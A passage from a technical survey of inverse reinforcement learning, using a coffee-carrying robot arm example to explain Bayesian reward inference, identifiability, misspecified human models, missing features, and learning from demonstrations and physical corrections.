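The methods so far return one set of weights, even when others fit almost as well. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate a probability for every candidate instead. They start with a prior, which gives each candidate's probability before any demonstrations, and apply Bayes' rule:

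P(θ | demonstrations) ∝ P(θ) × P(demonstrations | θ).

Suppose the coffee robot starts with three equally likely sets of weights: (1, 2, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2). With β = 1, the probability that a person demonstrates C is 0.49 under the first set, 0.31 under the second and 0.27 under the third. After one demonstration of C, the probabilities of the three sets are 0.46, 0.29 and 0.25. After five, they are 0.86, 0.09 and 0.04. The robot then favours the true weights, (1, 2, 2), but has not ruled out the others. A later section describes how it can plan with all three.

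Real weights can take any value, so Ramachandran and Amir use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the possible rewards that visits the more probable ones more often. Bajgar, Abate and Gatsis explain in *Walking The Values In Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that the basic method is slow because it has to solve a new planning problem at every step.

Ramachandran and Amir also model each action separately rather than the path as a whole. Ziebart and colleagues use an example with three routes, two of which share their first stretch of road, to show how this can go wrong. The action-based model gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, even though all three are equally good. The Bayesian approach does not require this model. Bobu and colleagues, for example, apply Bayes' rule to whole trajectories.

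### Approximating the sum over paths

With three paths, the sum in the noisy-rational formula is easy to calculate. An arm with seven joints and 21 waypoints has 147 joint angles, so even if each could take only ten values, there would be 10¹⁴⁷ possible paths. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing every route on a road network by working backwards from the destination, combining the totals at each junction, and then working forwards to find how often routes drawn from the model include each road. This works because the network has a manageable number of junctions, but a grid of joint positions would be far too large.

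Bobu and colleagues replace the full set of paths with a sample of 1,500. They draw random weights, use the TrajOpt planner to find a good trajectory for each draw, and sum over these trajectories. The sample contains plausible movements that favour different features, and they can reuse it for every set of weights they consider. They say the approach has no theoretical justification but works well in practice.

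A poor sample can keep the robot from learning what a demonstration shows. Suppose the coffee robot's sample contained A and C but not B. Both A and C have a person exposure of 0.1, so the expected exposure would be 0.1 under any weights, the same as in the demonstration. The person weight would stay at zero no matter how often someone demonstrated C. Bobu and colleagues suggest importance sampling as an improvement, which corrects for drawing some kinds of path more often than others but not for missing a kind of path entirely.

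They also mention the Laplace approximation, which considers only small changes to the demonstrated path. If δ is such a change, g is the slope of the cost at the demonstration and H is its curvature, then

cost ≈ C(demonstration) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

If the cost curves upwards in every direction, the sum over all changes becomes an integral with a known formula, and

log P(demonstration) ≈ −(β/2) gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log det H + constant.

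The first term is highest when the slope is zero, as it is at the bottom of a valley. The second is higher when the valley is steep. Suppose someone demonstrates x = 0.5 for the cup that two people want close to them, with cost w₁x² + w₂(x − 1)². The slope there is w₁ − w₂, so the first term is highest when the weights are equal. The curvature is 2(w₁ + w₂), so the second term keeps rising as the weights grow, and the weights again need a limit.

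This approximation needs no sample, and with suitable software it can handle many joints. But it compares the demonstration only with nearby paths. In the coffee cup example, it would compare C with slightly different detours, but never with a path over the laptop.

### Different weights for the same demonstrations

Even if we know exactly how often a person takes each path, we may not be able to determine the weights. Suppose the person takes A, B and C with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. With β = 1, weights of 1, 4.11 and 4.30 give those probabilities, and so do weights of 2, 5.26 and 5.13. The second set is higher by about 1, 1.14 and 0.83, which raises the cost of each path by 2.0. The predicted choices stay the same because they depend only on the differences in cost. Adding any multiple of these increases to the first set also leaves the choices unchanged, so infinitely many sets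 of weights fit equally well.

The two sets of weights can still lead to different paths elsewhere. For example, a detour that adds one metre and removes 0.3 units of laptop exposure reduces the cost by 0.23 under the first set but raises it by 0.42 under the second, so only a robot with the first set would take it.

Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this ambiguity matters less for imitating behaviour than for learning what a person wants. The estimators resolve it by favouring a large margin, small weights or a particular prior, but none of these is evidence about the person. In the Bayesian method, two sets of weights that predict the same choices keep their relative probability from the prior, however many demonstrations the robot sees.

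Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that demonstrations of the same reward in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity about the reward, if the demonstrator is noisy and their choice probabilities are known. How much a demonstration helps depends on the scene. In the scene with a 2.2-metre detour, the two sets of weights above predict that the person will take the detour 84% and 78% of the time. With a 2.6-metre detour, they predict 78% and 62%, so fewer demonstrations are needed to tell them apart.

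### Choosing scenes so that the reward transfers

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues study how a robot should choose where to ask for demonstrations. It chooses from a fixed list of environments that share the same true reward but can differ in how actions move the robot or in where things start, so moving the laptop would count as a new environment. The aim is to learn a reward that works well in all of them, measured by the largest loss in any one.

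At first the robot has too little data to judge which environments are informative, so it requests demonstrations in each one in turn. It then estimates how much each environment would reveal about the parts of the reward that remain uncertain, and requests the next demonstration in the most informative one. In the coffee cup example, another demonstration in the original scene would reveal nothing about the direction (1, 1.14, 0.83), but one in a scene with a longer detour would reveal something about it.

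The researchers prove an upper limit on the largest loss after the warm-up. The limit holds with high probability and roughly halves each time the number of demonstrations doubles. Apart from logarithmic factors, it depends on how many independent directions in the reward the environments can reveal and on how noisy the demonstrations are, but not on the number of environments, which affects only the length of the warm-up. Their guarantee for a robot that keeps cycling through the environments gets worse as the number of environments grows, because the robot may use most of its demonstrations in environments that reveal nothing new.

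For an environment outside the list, the limit has a second part that more demonstrations cannot reduce. It comes from directions in the reward that matter in that environment but are not revealed by any environment on the list. For example, if the laptop is directly in front of the person in every available scene, the demonstrations cannot show how the weight is split between the laptop and the person.

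The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the robot knows how noisy the demonstrator is. An extension allows the assumed noise level to be wrong, but this introduces additional error. The proof also assumes that the robot itself acts noisily under the learned reward. Its behaviour then changes smoothly with the weights, so the loss grows with the square of the error in the weights when that error is small. A robot that always takes the highest-reward path can jump from C to B after a small change in the weights, and the guarantee does not cover such jumps.

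The tests used small simulated environments. In one test, the demonstrator had to reach goals in 100 mazes, each with 49 positions. A version that chose the most informative maze from the start, without a warm-up, did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60. In a separate test with varied random environments, the version without a warm-up also did best on new environments, but the proof does not cover that version. Choosing among environments brought no benefit when they all revealed the same information.

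The robot often chose mazes in which the demonstrator could not reach any goal. In an open maze of this kind, the demonstrator wandered at random, which showed that no reachable position was better than another.

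## When people do not behave as the model assumes

Every estimator in the previous section uses a model of the person to turn behaviour into weights. If the model is wrong, more demonstrations may not help, because the robot will misread them in the same way.

### Showing one thing and wanting another

The estimators assume that people demonstrate what they want the robot to do. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption with 15 students, who first drove a 9.6-mile route in a simulator. In a later session, the students rode through parts of the route as passengers while the simulated car drove in four styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. They did not know that one of the styles was theirs. To keep them from recognising it, the researchers changed the scenery, reordered the tasks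 and smoothed the recorded driving.

The participants rated how much they would like each style for everyday use and how closely it resembled their own driving. The researchers scored how defensive each style was from features such as the distance to the car in front, the braking distance and the speed in turns.

Nine of the 15 participants preferred a style other than their own on at least one of the four tasks. On average, participants preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012), but the difference was significant on only two of the tasks. On another, they tended to choose a less defensive style.

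Depending on the task, 80% to 93% of participants preferred the driving style they believed was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% were wrong about which style that was. Asking people whether they want a car that drives as they do would therefore have given a misleading answer.

The study was small, and its main test treated several choices by the same person as separate data points, which can make a result look more certain than it is. The simulator also gave no sensation of movement, which may have affected how fast the rides felt. The study offered only four styles, so the researchers could not find out each person's ideal.

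The same thing could happen with the coffee cup. Suppose a person wants the robot to take path C but trusts their own grip, so they guide the arm along path A, straight over the laptop. One maximum-entropy step of size 1 changes the weights from their true values of 1, 2 and 2 to 1.46, 1.49 and 2.15. Path A now has a cost of 2.87 and path C a cost of 3.00, so the robot goes over the laptop. The estimator worked correctly, but the weights describe how the person moves the arm, not how they want the robot to move it. Basu and colleagues conclude that robots need other kinds of input, since people may be unable to demonstrate the style they want.

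### Options the person did not have

To use the noisy-rational formula, the robot usually has to guess which other paths the person could have chosen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

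Suppose the person with the coffee cup cannot reach far enough to guide the arm along path C. They choose A, which costs 2.8, over B, which costs 2.9. If the robot assumes that C was available and that the person always takes the best path, it concludes that the laptop weight is below 1.14. It then takes A, although it could have taken C, and its regret is 0.6.

Freedman and her co-authors simulated several versions of this error in four grid worlds containing lava, with 24 cases of each. The simulated person always picked the best option they had. The researchers compared each robot with one that knew the person's real options, so negative regret means the error helped.

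| Did the person have the best option? | Options the robot assumed | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of the person's | 0.04 |
| Yes | All of the person's, plus others | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some of the person's, plus others | −0.001 |
| No | All of the person's, plus others | 0.228 |
| No | Some of the person's, plus others | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors did not change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the robot's list with the person's turns one kind of error into the other. If the person would choose the same option from either list, the swap also turns any loss into an equal gain. The expected regret is provably zero when both orders are equally likely.

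In the last row, the mean is high because of a few very bad cases, including one with a regret of 24.7. These can occur when the person's choice is the worst option on the robot's list. Suppose the person with the cup can choose only B or an even worse path that is not on the list, so they choose B. The robot's method treats A, B and C as the available choices, of which B is the worst under the true weights. Since B also has the most exposure to the person, the robot lowers the person weight. If it keeps seeing B, the maximum-entropy method eventually makes the weight negative, and the robot is then rewarded for carrying hot coffee close to the person.

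The researchers suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, because this makes the worst kind of error less likely. But assuming too many can still cause errors, as it did for the robot that wrongly thought C was available. In another simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal square, while the robot assumed they had also considered a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. That mistake caused a regret of 0.666. In the other simulations, the researchers drew the lists of options at random, so the averages in the table do not show how often each error would occur with real people.

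### Known and unknown irrationality

People also make systematic mistakes in planning. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, represent these mistakes as changes to the Bellman update, a standard formula for how good it is to be in a state s:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r + γV(s′)].

For each action a, the formula adds the immediate reward r to the discounted value of the next state s′ and averages this sum over the possible next states. It then selects the action with the highest average. Changing different parts of the formula produces different kinds of irrationality. For example, a person who overestimates their control has the wrong probabilities P, and a short-sighted person has a γ that is too low or plans only a few steps ahead.

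The researchers simulated people with these biases because they could not check the robot's answer against a real person's true reward. They first gave the robot a correct model of each bias. In small random decision problems, the robot learned more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one in at least one setting of every bias they tried, except one based on loss aversion.

Their driving example shows how this can happen. A simulated driver has to merge into traffic, and the robot has to work out which of four rewards the driver is pursuing. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the same two cars whatever the reward. Drivers who plan only three or five steps ahead do the same under most of the rewards, but they leave the road to overtake the car in front if they care enough about speed.

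| Steps planned ahead | Average log loss | Equivalent probability of the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the robot gives the true reward. With four candidates, a probability of 25% is no better than guessing, so the robot learned almost nothing from the driver who planned furthest ahead.

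Random mistakes can be informative for a similar reason. A perfectly rational person takes path C whether their weights are 1, 2 and 2 or 1, 20 and 20. A noisy person with β = 1 takes C about half the time with the first set of weights and almost always with the second, so a robot that knows β can tell the two sets apart.

The benefit depends on having the right model. When the robot treated people with other biases as noisily rational, it often did worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations and kept its prior. In one grid world, a short-sighted person went to a nearby reward because they had not planned far enough ahead to consider a larger one. The robot assumed they had compared the two, so it concluded that the nearby reward was worth almost as much.

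The model of human behavior does not always have to be exact. In many of the simulations, a robot given the kind of bias but not its strength did much better than one using the standard model of noisy rationality. The robot also did better than with the standard model when its model used the wrong form of short-sightedness, such as planning a fixed number of steps ahead instead of discounting the future too heavily.

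### How much a small error in the model can matter

Nobody has an exact model of human behaviour, so we would like small errors in the model to cause only small errors in the weights. Hong and colleagues measure the error in the model with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a single choice, this is

D(true ‖ model) = Σ P_true log(P_true / P_model).

The divergence is zero when the model's probabilities are correct. If a person takes paths A, B and C with probabilities of 0.27, 0.24 and 0.49, and the model gives each path a probability of one third, the divergence is about 0.05.

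Their first theorem covers any task with continuous actions, any model and any set of demonstrations. For every ε above zero, however small, it proves that there could be a person whose behaviour diverges from the model by less than ε in every state and under every set of weights, but for whom

‖θ̂ − θ\*‖² > ½ max ‖θ − θ′‖².

Here θ\* is the true set of weights, θ̂ is the estimate, and the maximum is over all pairs of weight sets that the robot considers. The squared error is therefore more than half its largest possible value. The demonstrated actions are the ones this person is most likely to take, so unlucky data does not explain the error.

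The proof invents a person whose bias is chosen to fit the demonstrations. In a simple example, actions and the reward parameter both lie between 0 and 1, and a higher parameter favours higher actions. The robot sees the action 1 and infers a parameter near 1. But when this person's parameter is almost 0, they overvalue actions in a tiny interval around 1, which multiplies the relative probability of those actions by a billion. If the interval is narrow enough, the bias barely changes their overall behaviour, but a parameter near 0 now explains the observed action best. A real person is unlikely to have a bias towards the exact actions that the robot happens to record.

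The second theorem rules out such people by assuming strong log-concavity. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the weights, curves downwards at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c, where c is above zero. Under this assumption,

E‖θ̂ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[D(true ‖ model)].

The left side averages over sets of demonstrations, and the right side averages over the states the person visits. The expected squared error in the weights is at most 2/c times the average divergence between the person and the model. If c is 0.5 and the average divergence is 0.05, the expected squared error is at most 0.2, which corresponds to an error of about 0.45 in the weights.

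The reason is easiest to see with unlimited demonstrations. Under the robot's model, the estimated weights fit the demonstrations at least as well as the true weights do. They can improve the average log-probability by at most the divergence, because no model can predict a person better than the person's actual choice probabilities do. If the true weights are a distance d from the estimated ones, the curvature makes them fit worse by at least cd²/2. So d² is at most 2/c times the divergence.

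The theorem also assumes that only one set of weights fits best. The coffee robot does not meet these conditions in its original scene, because the log-probability is flat in the direction (1, 1.14, 0.83), which makes c zero. Hong and her co-authors give another exception, a small grid in which moving up is best when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The probability of moving up therefore has two peaks, which log-concavity does not allow.

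The researchers also derive limits on the divergence for particular biases, but these can be very loose. If the largest reward is R, there are |A| actions, and the person discounts by γ\* while the robot assumes γ̂, the divergence is at most

2|A|R |γ̂ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ̂)(1 − γ\*)).

For the five actions in the grid worlds, a largest reward of 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, this limit is 500. The parameter in these grid worlds could only lie between 1 and 4, so its squared error could never exceed 9.

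Their experiments are more encouraging than these formulas. In three grid worlds, simulated people chose between a distant goal and a closer, smaller reward. Some underestimated how often they would slip in the wrong direction, and others were short-sighted. The error in the inferred value of the goal grew less than proportionally with the divergence. The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The robot had to infer where the pad was from simulated players who either misjudged the power of the engines or had not finished learning the game.

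The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers moved the robot's model from near-perfect play towards the imitation, the robot estimated the pad's position more accurately. These results support the second theorem, but the robot had to infer only one number in each test, rather than divide weight among several features as the coffee robot does.

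### The argument that inference is highly sensitive

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the exact conditions under which a wrong model still leads to the right conclusions. They show that a robot using the noisy-rational model learns a reward that correctly identifies the best behaviour, as long as the person has some chance of taking every action and is most likely to take the best ones. But the robot is guaranteed to rank all behaviours correctly only if the model is wrong about nothing except β. These results assume unlimited data.

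Suppose the person takes A, B and C with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The fitted weights correctly rank C first, but they also rank B above A. If something blocks C, the robot takes B when it should take A, with a regret of 0.1.

Neither guarantee holds if the discount factor or the assumed effects of actions are even slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate acknowledged that a nearly correct value would presumably lead to similar behaviour, but their method had no way to measure the error in the reward, so it could not distinguish a small error from a large one.

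Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to using the distance between rewards, the measure Hong and her co-authors use, because it doesn't show whether two rewards rank paths the same way. For the coffee robot, weights of 1, 2 and 2 are a distance of 27 from weights of 10, 20 and 20, but the difference is harmless because both sets rank every path the same way. Weights of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.02 are only 0.06 from −0.01, −0.02 and −0.02, which rank the paths in the opposite order.

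The alternative measure first removes from each reward any part that cannot affect how it ranks behaviours. It then scales both rewards to a length of one and takes half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the two rewards rank all behaviours the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. A value of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees between the scaled rewards. Unlike the plain distance, this measure gives upper and lower limits on the worst regret, as a share of the range of possible rewards.

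By this measure, even a tiny error in the discount factor can lead to an error of 0.5 or more. The proof relies on changes to the reward that do not affect behaviour. Give each state s a number Φ(s), and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along any path, the discounted additions cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, so they do not change which path is best. We therefore cannot tell from demonstrations whether the true reward includes them.

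If the robot assumes a discount factor of 0.98 but the correct one is 0.97, the additions no longer cancel completely, and each step leaves 0.01Φ(s′). If Φ is 1,000 in some state, entering that state leaves 10 extra units of reward, which could outweigh everything the person cares about. A large enough Φ has this effect however close the two discount factors are. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for errors in the assumed effects of actions.

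### How far the two groups disagree

The theorems are compatible because they measure different errors under different assumptions. Suppose a person's weights are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.02, with β = 1. The person takes each path about a third of the time. Reversing the signs of the weights changes each path's probability by at most 0.3 percentage points, so a very slight misreading of the person's behaviour could make the robot infer the opposite preferences. The distance between the two sets of weights is only 0.06, but Skalse and Abate's measure would give the error its highest value, 1.

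If this person really is almost indifferent, the mistake hardly matters, since the regret cannot exceed 0.007. But if they have strong preferences and behaved almost at random because the arm was heavy, the regret could be 0.7. The robot cannot tell which is the case from demonstrations alone. Skalse and Abate's objection is therefore most serious when people's behaviour is very noisy.

They also criticise the assumptions behind the second theorem. In most real problems, several rewards tie for the best fit to the data, and they consider strong log-concavity an opaque condition that Hong and colleagues left mostly unexamined. The coffee robot example supports this criticism, since it violates both assumptions until the robot sees other scenes.

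However, Skalse and Abate describe the worst case, which may be rare. Both groups also expect better models of people to help. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites the simulations by Chan and colleagues as evidence that the error in the reward can fall as the model improves. The main remaining dispute is how often real people and tasks resemble the bad cases. The experiments with a single unknown number cannot settle that for a robot with several weights.

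The results for the discount factor also depend on which rewards the robot can represent. The proof needs a reward that can take any value for any movement between states. A robot with three features and a weight vector of fixed length can represent far fewer rewards, and this may exclude the most harmful ones. Skalse and Abate accept that this restriction could weaken their negative results, as long as the robot can still represent the person's true reward.

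## What the robot learns when a feature is missing, and how it can tell

The estimators described so far choose weights for the robot's features that make the demonstrations as probable as possible, even when the person was acting on a feature the robot doesn't measure. In that case, the weights absorb part of the missing feature's influence, and their values depend on how that feature relates to the ones the robot does measure.

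### A demonstration that no sensible weights explain

Suppose the coffee robot measures only length and laptop exposure, and the person demonstrates path C to keep the cup away from themselves. On those two features, paths B and C differ only in length, and C is longer, so no pair of non-negative weights makes the robot prefer C.

If weights can be negative, the robot finds an explanation easily. Any negative length weight, combined with a positive laptop weight, makes C the optimal path. Starting from weights of 1 and 2, with β = 1 and a step size of 1, the maximum-entropy method reaches a length weight of −0.08 on its third step.

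The robot has now inferred that the person likes long paths. If the person leaves the room and takes the laptop, the robot will choose a three-metre loop over a direct path of one metre, with a regret of 2.0. An engineer can prevent this by forbidding negative weights, but further demonstrations of C will then push the length weight to zero. At zero, the robot has no reason to choose C over B, so its planner may return either.

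### A substitute feature

A missing feature does more damage when a known feature can stand in for it. Suppose a different person has true weights of 1 for length, 0 for laptop exposure and 2 for their own safety. The robot again measures only length and laptop exposure. In training, the laptop is directly in front of the person, and a detour avoids both.

| Scene | Path | Length | Laptop exposure | Person exposure | True cost |
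|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Direct | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Training | Detour | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| New | Past the person | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| New | Over the laptop | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

The person demonstrates the detour. With the length weight fixed at 1, the robot infers that the laptop weight is above 1, since otherwise the direct path would be at least as good. Someone then moves the laptop to the other side of the table. In the new scene, any laptop weight above 0.4 makes the robot carry the cup past the person, so every weight the robot considers possible leads to the wrong path. The regret is 1.4, which is more than the total cost of the right path.

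The robot could not have detected the problem from the training scene, because the detour reduces both exposures by the same amount. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) gives a similar example from driving. A car's brake indicator comes on whenever the driver brakes, so a learned reward may depend on the indicator even though the indicator is not why the driver brakes.

*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) defines the teaching risk, a measure of how much harm a missing feature can do. It is the share of the true weight vector's length that lies in directions the robot cannot observe. For a robot that lacks one feature, this is the size of the missing weight divided by the length of the vector. The teaching risk is 2/3 for the first person, whose weights are 1, 2 and 2, and 0.89 for the second.

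If the robot matches the person's totals on every feature it knows, the true costs of their paths can still differ by up to

teaching risk × ‖θ\*‖ × ‖Φ(robot's path) − Φ(person's path)‖.

For example, a robot that doesn't measure person exposure can't distinguish C from a path with the same length and laptop exposure but a person exposure of 0.7. For the first person, that path's reward is 1.2 lower than C's, which is exactly the limit of 2/3 × 3 × 0.6.

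A perfect demonstration can even be a poor way to teach such a robot. Haug and colleagues describe a row of five cells with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and a learner that can recognise only the middle cell. The best behaviour is to go right and then move back and forth between the last two cells. To the learner, this looks the same as going left and moving between the first two, which earns far less. If the teacher instead moves between the third and fourth cells, the demonstration earns less, but the learner can confuse it only with moving between the second and third, so the worst possible outcome is better.

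### Asking whether any weights fit

Keeping a probability for every set of weights does not solve the problem, because Bayes' rule compares the sets with one another. Their probabilities must add up to one, so the least bad set can get nearly all of the probability.

*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a simulated arm that helps a person steer towards a goal. The robot knew two goals, but the simulated input moved the arm efficiently towards a third. The robot soon assigned a probability of 1 to one of the goals it knew. If it had used this probability to decide how much to help, it would have taken full control and moved the arm to the wrong goal.

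Instead of fixing β in advance, Bobu and colleagues infer it together with the weights. After each demonstration ξ, the robot updates its belief b about every combination of weights and β:

b′(θ, β) ∝ P(ξ | θ, β) × b(θ, β).

The probability on the right is the noisy-rational formula. If some weights explain the demonstration well, the belief moves towards those weights and a high β. If none do, it moves towards low values of β, which represent almost random choices. At β = 0, every set of weights gives the demonstration the same probability, so the robot learns nothing about the weights from it.

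The next table shows the probability of path C under several sets of weights, each scaled to length one so that β values are comparable.

| Weights for length, laptop and person | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, feature missing | 0.32 | 0.21 | < 0.001 |
| 1, 1, feature missing | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 1, 2, feature missing | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 0, 1, feature missing | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
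| 1, 2, 2 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.81 |

A high β fits best when the robot has all three features, but a low β fits best when it lacks the person feature and gives length some weight. If the robot considers only the first three rows and gives them equal initial probabilities, the probability of β = 10 is below 0.001 after five demonstrations of C.

The fourth row shows how the best β can be high even when a feature is missing. A robot that ignores length rates B and C equally, so it predicts C half the time. C avoids the laptop as well as the person, so laptop exposure can partly take the place of the missing feature.

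For real robot arms, Bobu and colleagues consider 19 sets of weights and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100. If the most probable β is below a chosen threshold for every set of weights, the robot can stop and ask for clarification, ignore the input, or plan with its updated belief, which will have changed little. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) uses a low β as the signal to teach the robot a new feature, as the next section describes.

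Zurek and colleagues estimate a separate β for each known goal by comparing the cost of the person's movement with the cost of the best route to that goal. When the arm was heading toward the unknown goal, β stayed low for both known goals, so the robot would have left the person in full control.

### Four cases with real demonstrations

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a seven-joint arm as it carried a cup of coffee across a laptop, from a shelf to just above a table. The robot always used the same three features: efficiency, distance from the table and closeness to the laptop. The researchers varied what they asked people to demonstrate and analysed the recordings afterwards.

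In the task of keeping the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations each gave the robot high confidence in the right weights. The other two came too close to the laptop. With all 12 together, the robot still found the right weights, but its most probable β was about 1, compared with 100 for a single good demonstration.

Next, people kept the cup away from their own body, but the robot did not measure that distance. As intended, the probability spread almost evenly over all the weights and concentrated on the lowest values of β. Using all 12 demonstrations made these low values even more probable.

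The method worked less well when people gave the same kind of demonstration from a different starting position. Some of their paths avoided both the laptop and the body, and one such path could make the robot highly confident that the person cared only about the laptop. Other paths were the shortest that avoided the body, regardless of the laptop, and these gave a low β. The 12 demonstrations together also gave a low β, although the robot still somewhat favoured the laptop as the explanation. If everyone had chosen the first kind of path, the robot would have learned about the laptop instead of the body, with no low β to signal the mistake.

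In the remaining case, people kept the cup close to the table. The robot had a feature for this, which added up the cup's distance from the table at every waypoint. The best path under that feature drops to the table at once and stays there, but most people lowered the cup gradually. From a single demonstration like this, the robot estimated a low β, as if a feature were missing. From all 12 together, it learned the right weights and a reasonably high β. So a low β after one demonstration can be a false alarm, caused by a feature that does not match the way people think about the task.

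### Judging a push

People can also correct a robot by pushing it while it moves. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) describe a person who pushes a robot's arm away from their body. The robot doesn't measure its distance from people, but the push also happens to bring the arm closer to the table, so the robot learns to stay close to the table.

The robot has to respond while it is still moving, and checking every combination of weights and β would take too long. Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate β first, from how efficient the push was. The robot works out how the push u would bend the rest of its path and how the feature totals would change. It then searches for the smallest push, u\*, that would have changed them by the same amount. The estimate, in the slightly more general form that Bobu and colleagues give in 2020, is

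β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)),

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is how much the person is assumed to mind the effort.

Suppose the robot measures only height above the table, and only the downward part of a push changes that height. A person pushes 1 unit down and 3 units sideways, so the push has a squared size of 10. A push of 1 unit straight down would have lowered the arm just as much, with a squared size of 1. The difference is 9, so with k = 2 and λ = 1 the estimate is 2/(2 × 9) = 0.11. If the sideways part were only 0.1 units, the difference would be 0.01 and the estimate would be 100. A person who wanted the arm lower would have had no reason to push mostly sideways, so the first push was probably meant to change something other than height.

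The usual way to learn from a push, which assumes that the robot has the relevant feature, is

θ̂′ = θ̂ − α(Φ_D − Φ_R).

Here Φ_R contains the feature totals of the planned path, Φ_D those of the path bent by the push, and α sets the size of the step. If the push reduces a feature, that feature's cost weight goes up. The cautious version is

θ̂′ = θ̂ − αp(Φ_D − Φ_R),

where p is the probability that the robot's features explain the push. With α = 1, a push that lowers the height total by 0.5 raises the height weight by 0.5 under the usual rule. If p is 0.1, the weight rises by only 0.05.

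To calculate p, the robot compares two possibilities. If its features explain the push, the new path should have a low cost under the new weights. If they don't, the changes in the features are random noise around the planned path. The formula is

p = Γ₁ / (Γ₁ + Γ₀),

Γ₁ = P(explained | β̂) × exp(−θ̂′·(Φ_D − Φ_R)),

Γ₀ = P(unexplained | β̂) × (ν/π)^(k/2) × exp(−ν‖Φ_D − Φ_R‖²).

The new weights appear on both sides of the update equation, so the software solves it numerically. The number ν sets how small the random changes are expected to be. If ν is far too high or far too low, Γ₀ approaches zero and the robot goes back to learning from every push, so engineers have to calibrate ν.

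The robot also needs data to connect β̂ with the chance that a push is explained. The researchers had 12 people each push the arm to change its distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. They then ran the calculation with different features removed, so the same push could count as explained in one run and unexplained in another. β̂ was significantly higher for explained pushes (p = 0.0017) and close to zero for unexplained ones. Unexplained pushes still changed the robot's known features noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things the people did not mean.

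### What the correction study found

Bobu and colleagues then tested the cautious rule with 12 participants, ten of whom had a technical background. The arm carried the cup too high in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in the other two. In one task of each kind, the robot had the feature that the participant needed to correct, and in the other it lacked that feature. Every participant tried both learning rules without knowing how they worked.

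The researchers showed participants the path they should teach, so everyone had the same goal. Here they measured regret as the difference in feature totals, not cost, between that path and the robot's actual path.

| Measure | Feature present | Feature missing |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower with the cautious rule (p = 0.001) |
| Total movement of the weights during learning | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) | Less with the cautious rule (p = 0.0025) |

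On seven-point scales, participants reported less unintended learning with the cautious rule (p = 0.0046). Their ratings of whether the robot completed the task as they wanted, and whether it understood how they wanted it done, did not differ significantly between the two rules. This makes sense because a robot with no feature for the cup's angle cannot learn to keep the cup upright under either rule, and the cautious rule only stops the robot from changing its height as well.

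The study supports a fairly narrow conclusion because the robot knew only a few features, the tasks were simple, and participants knew exactly which feature to correct. People at home may push the robot for several reasons at once, and may push less efficiently than participants who had just seen the desired path.

### What a person's first orders can reveal

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that can either obey a person's orders or do what it thinks the person would prefer. The robot can do better than by always obeying if its model of the person is right and the person sometimes gives bad orders, but it may do worse if the model is missing features.

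Some orders show that a feature is missing. Suppose the coffee task has a fourth path, with length 1.4, laptop exposure 0.3 and no exposure to the person. Its true cost for the first person is 2.0, lower than C's 2.2, so they order the robot to take it. Plotted by length and laptop exposure alone, this path lies inside the triangle formed by A, B and C. No weights, positive or negative, can make a point inside a triangle better than all three corners, so a robot without the person feature would never choose this path.

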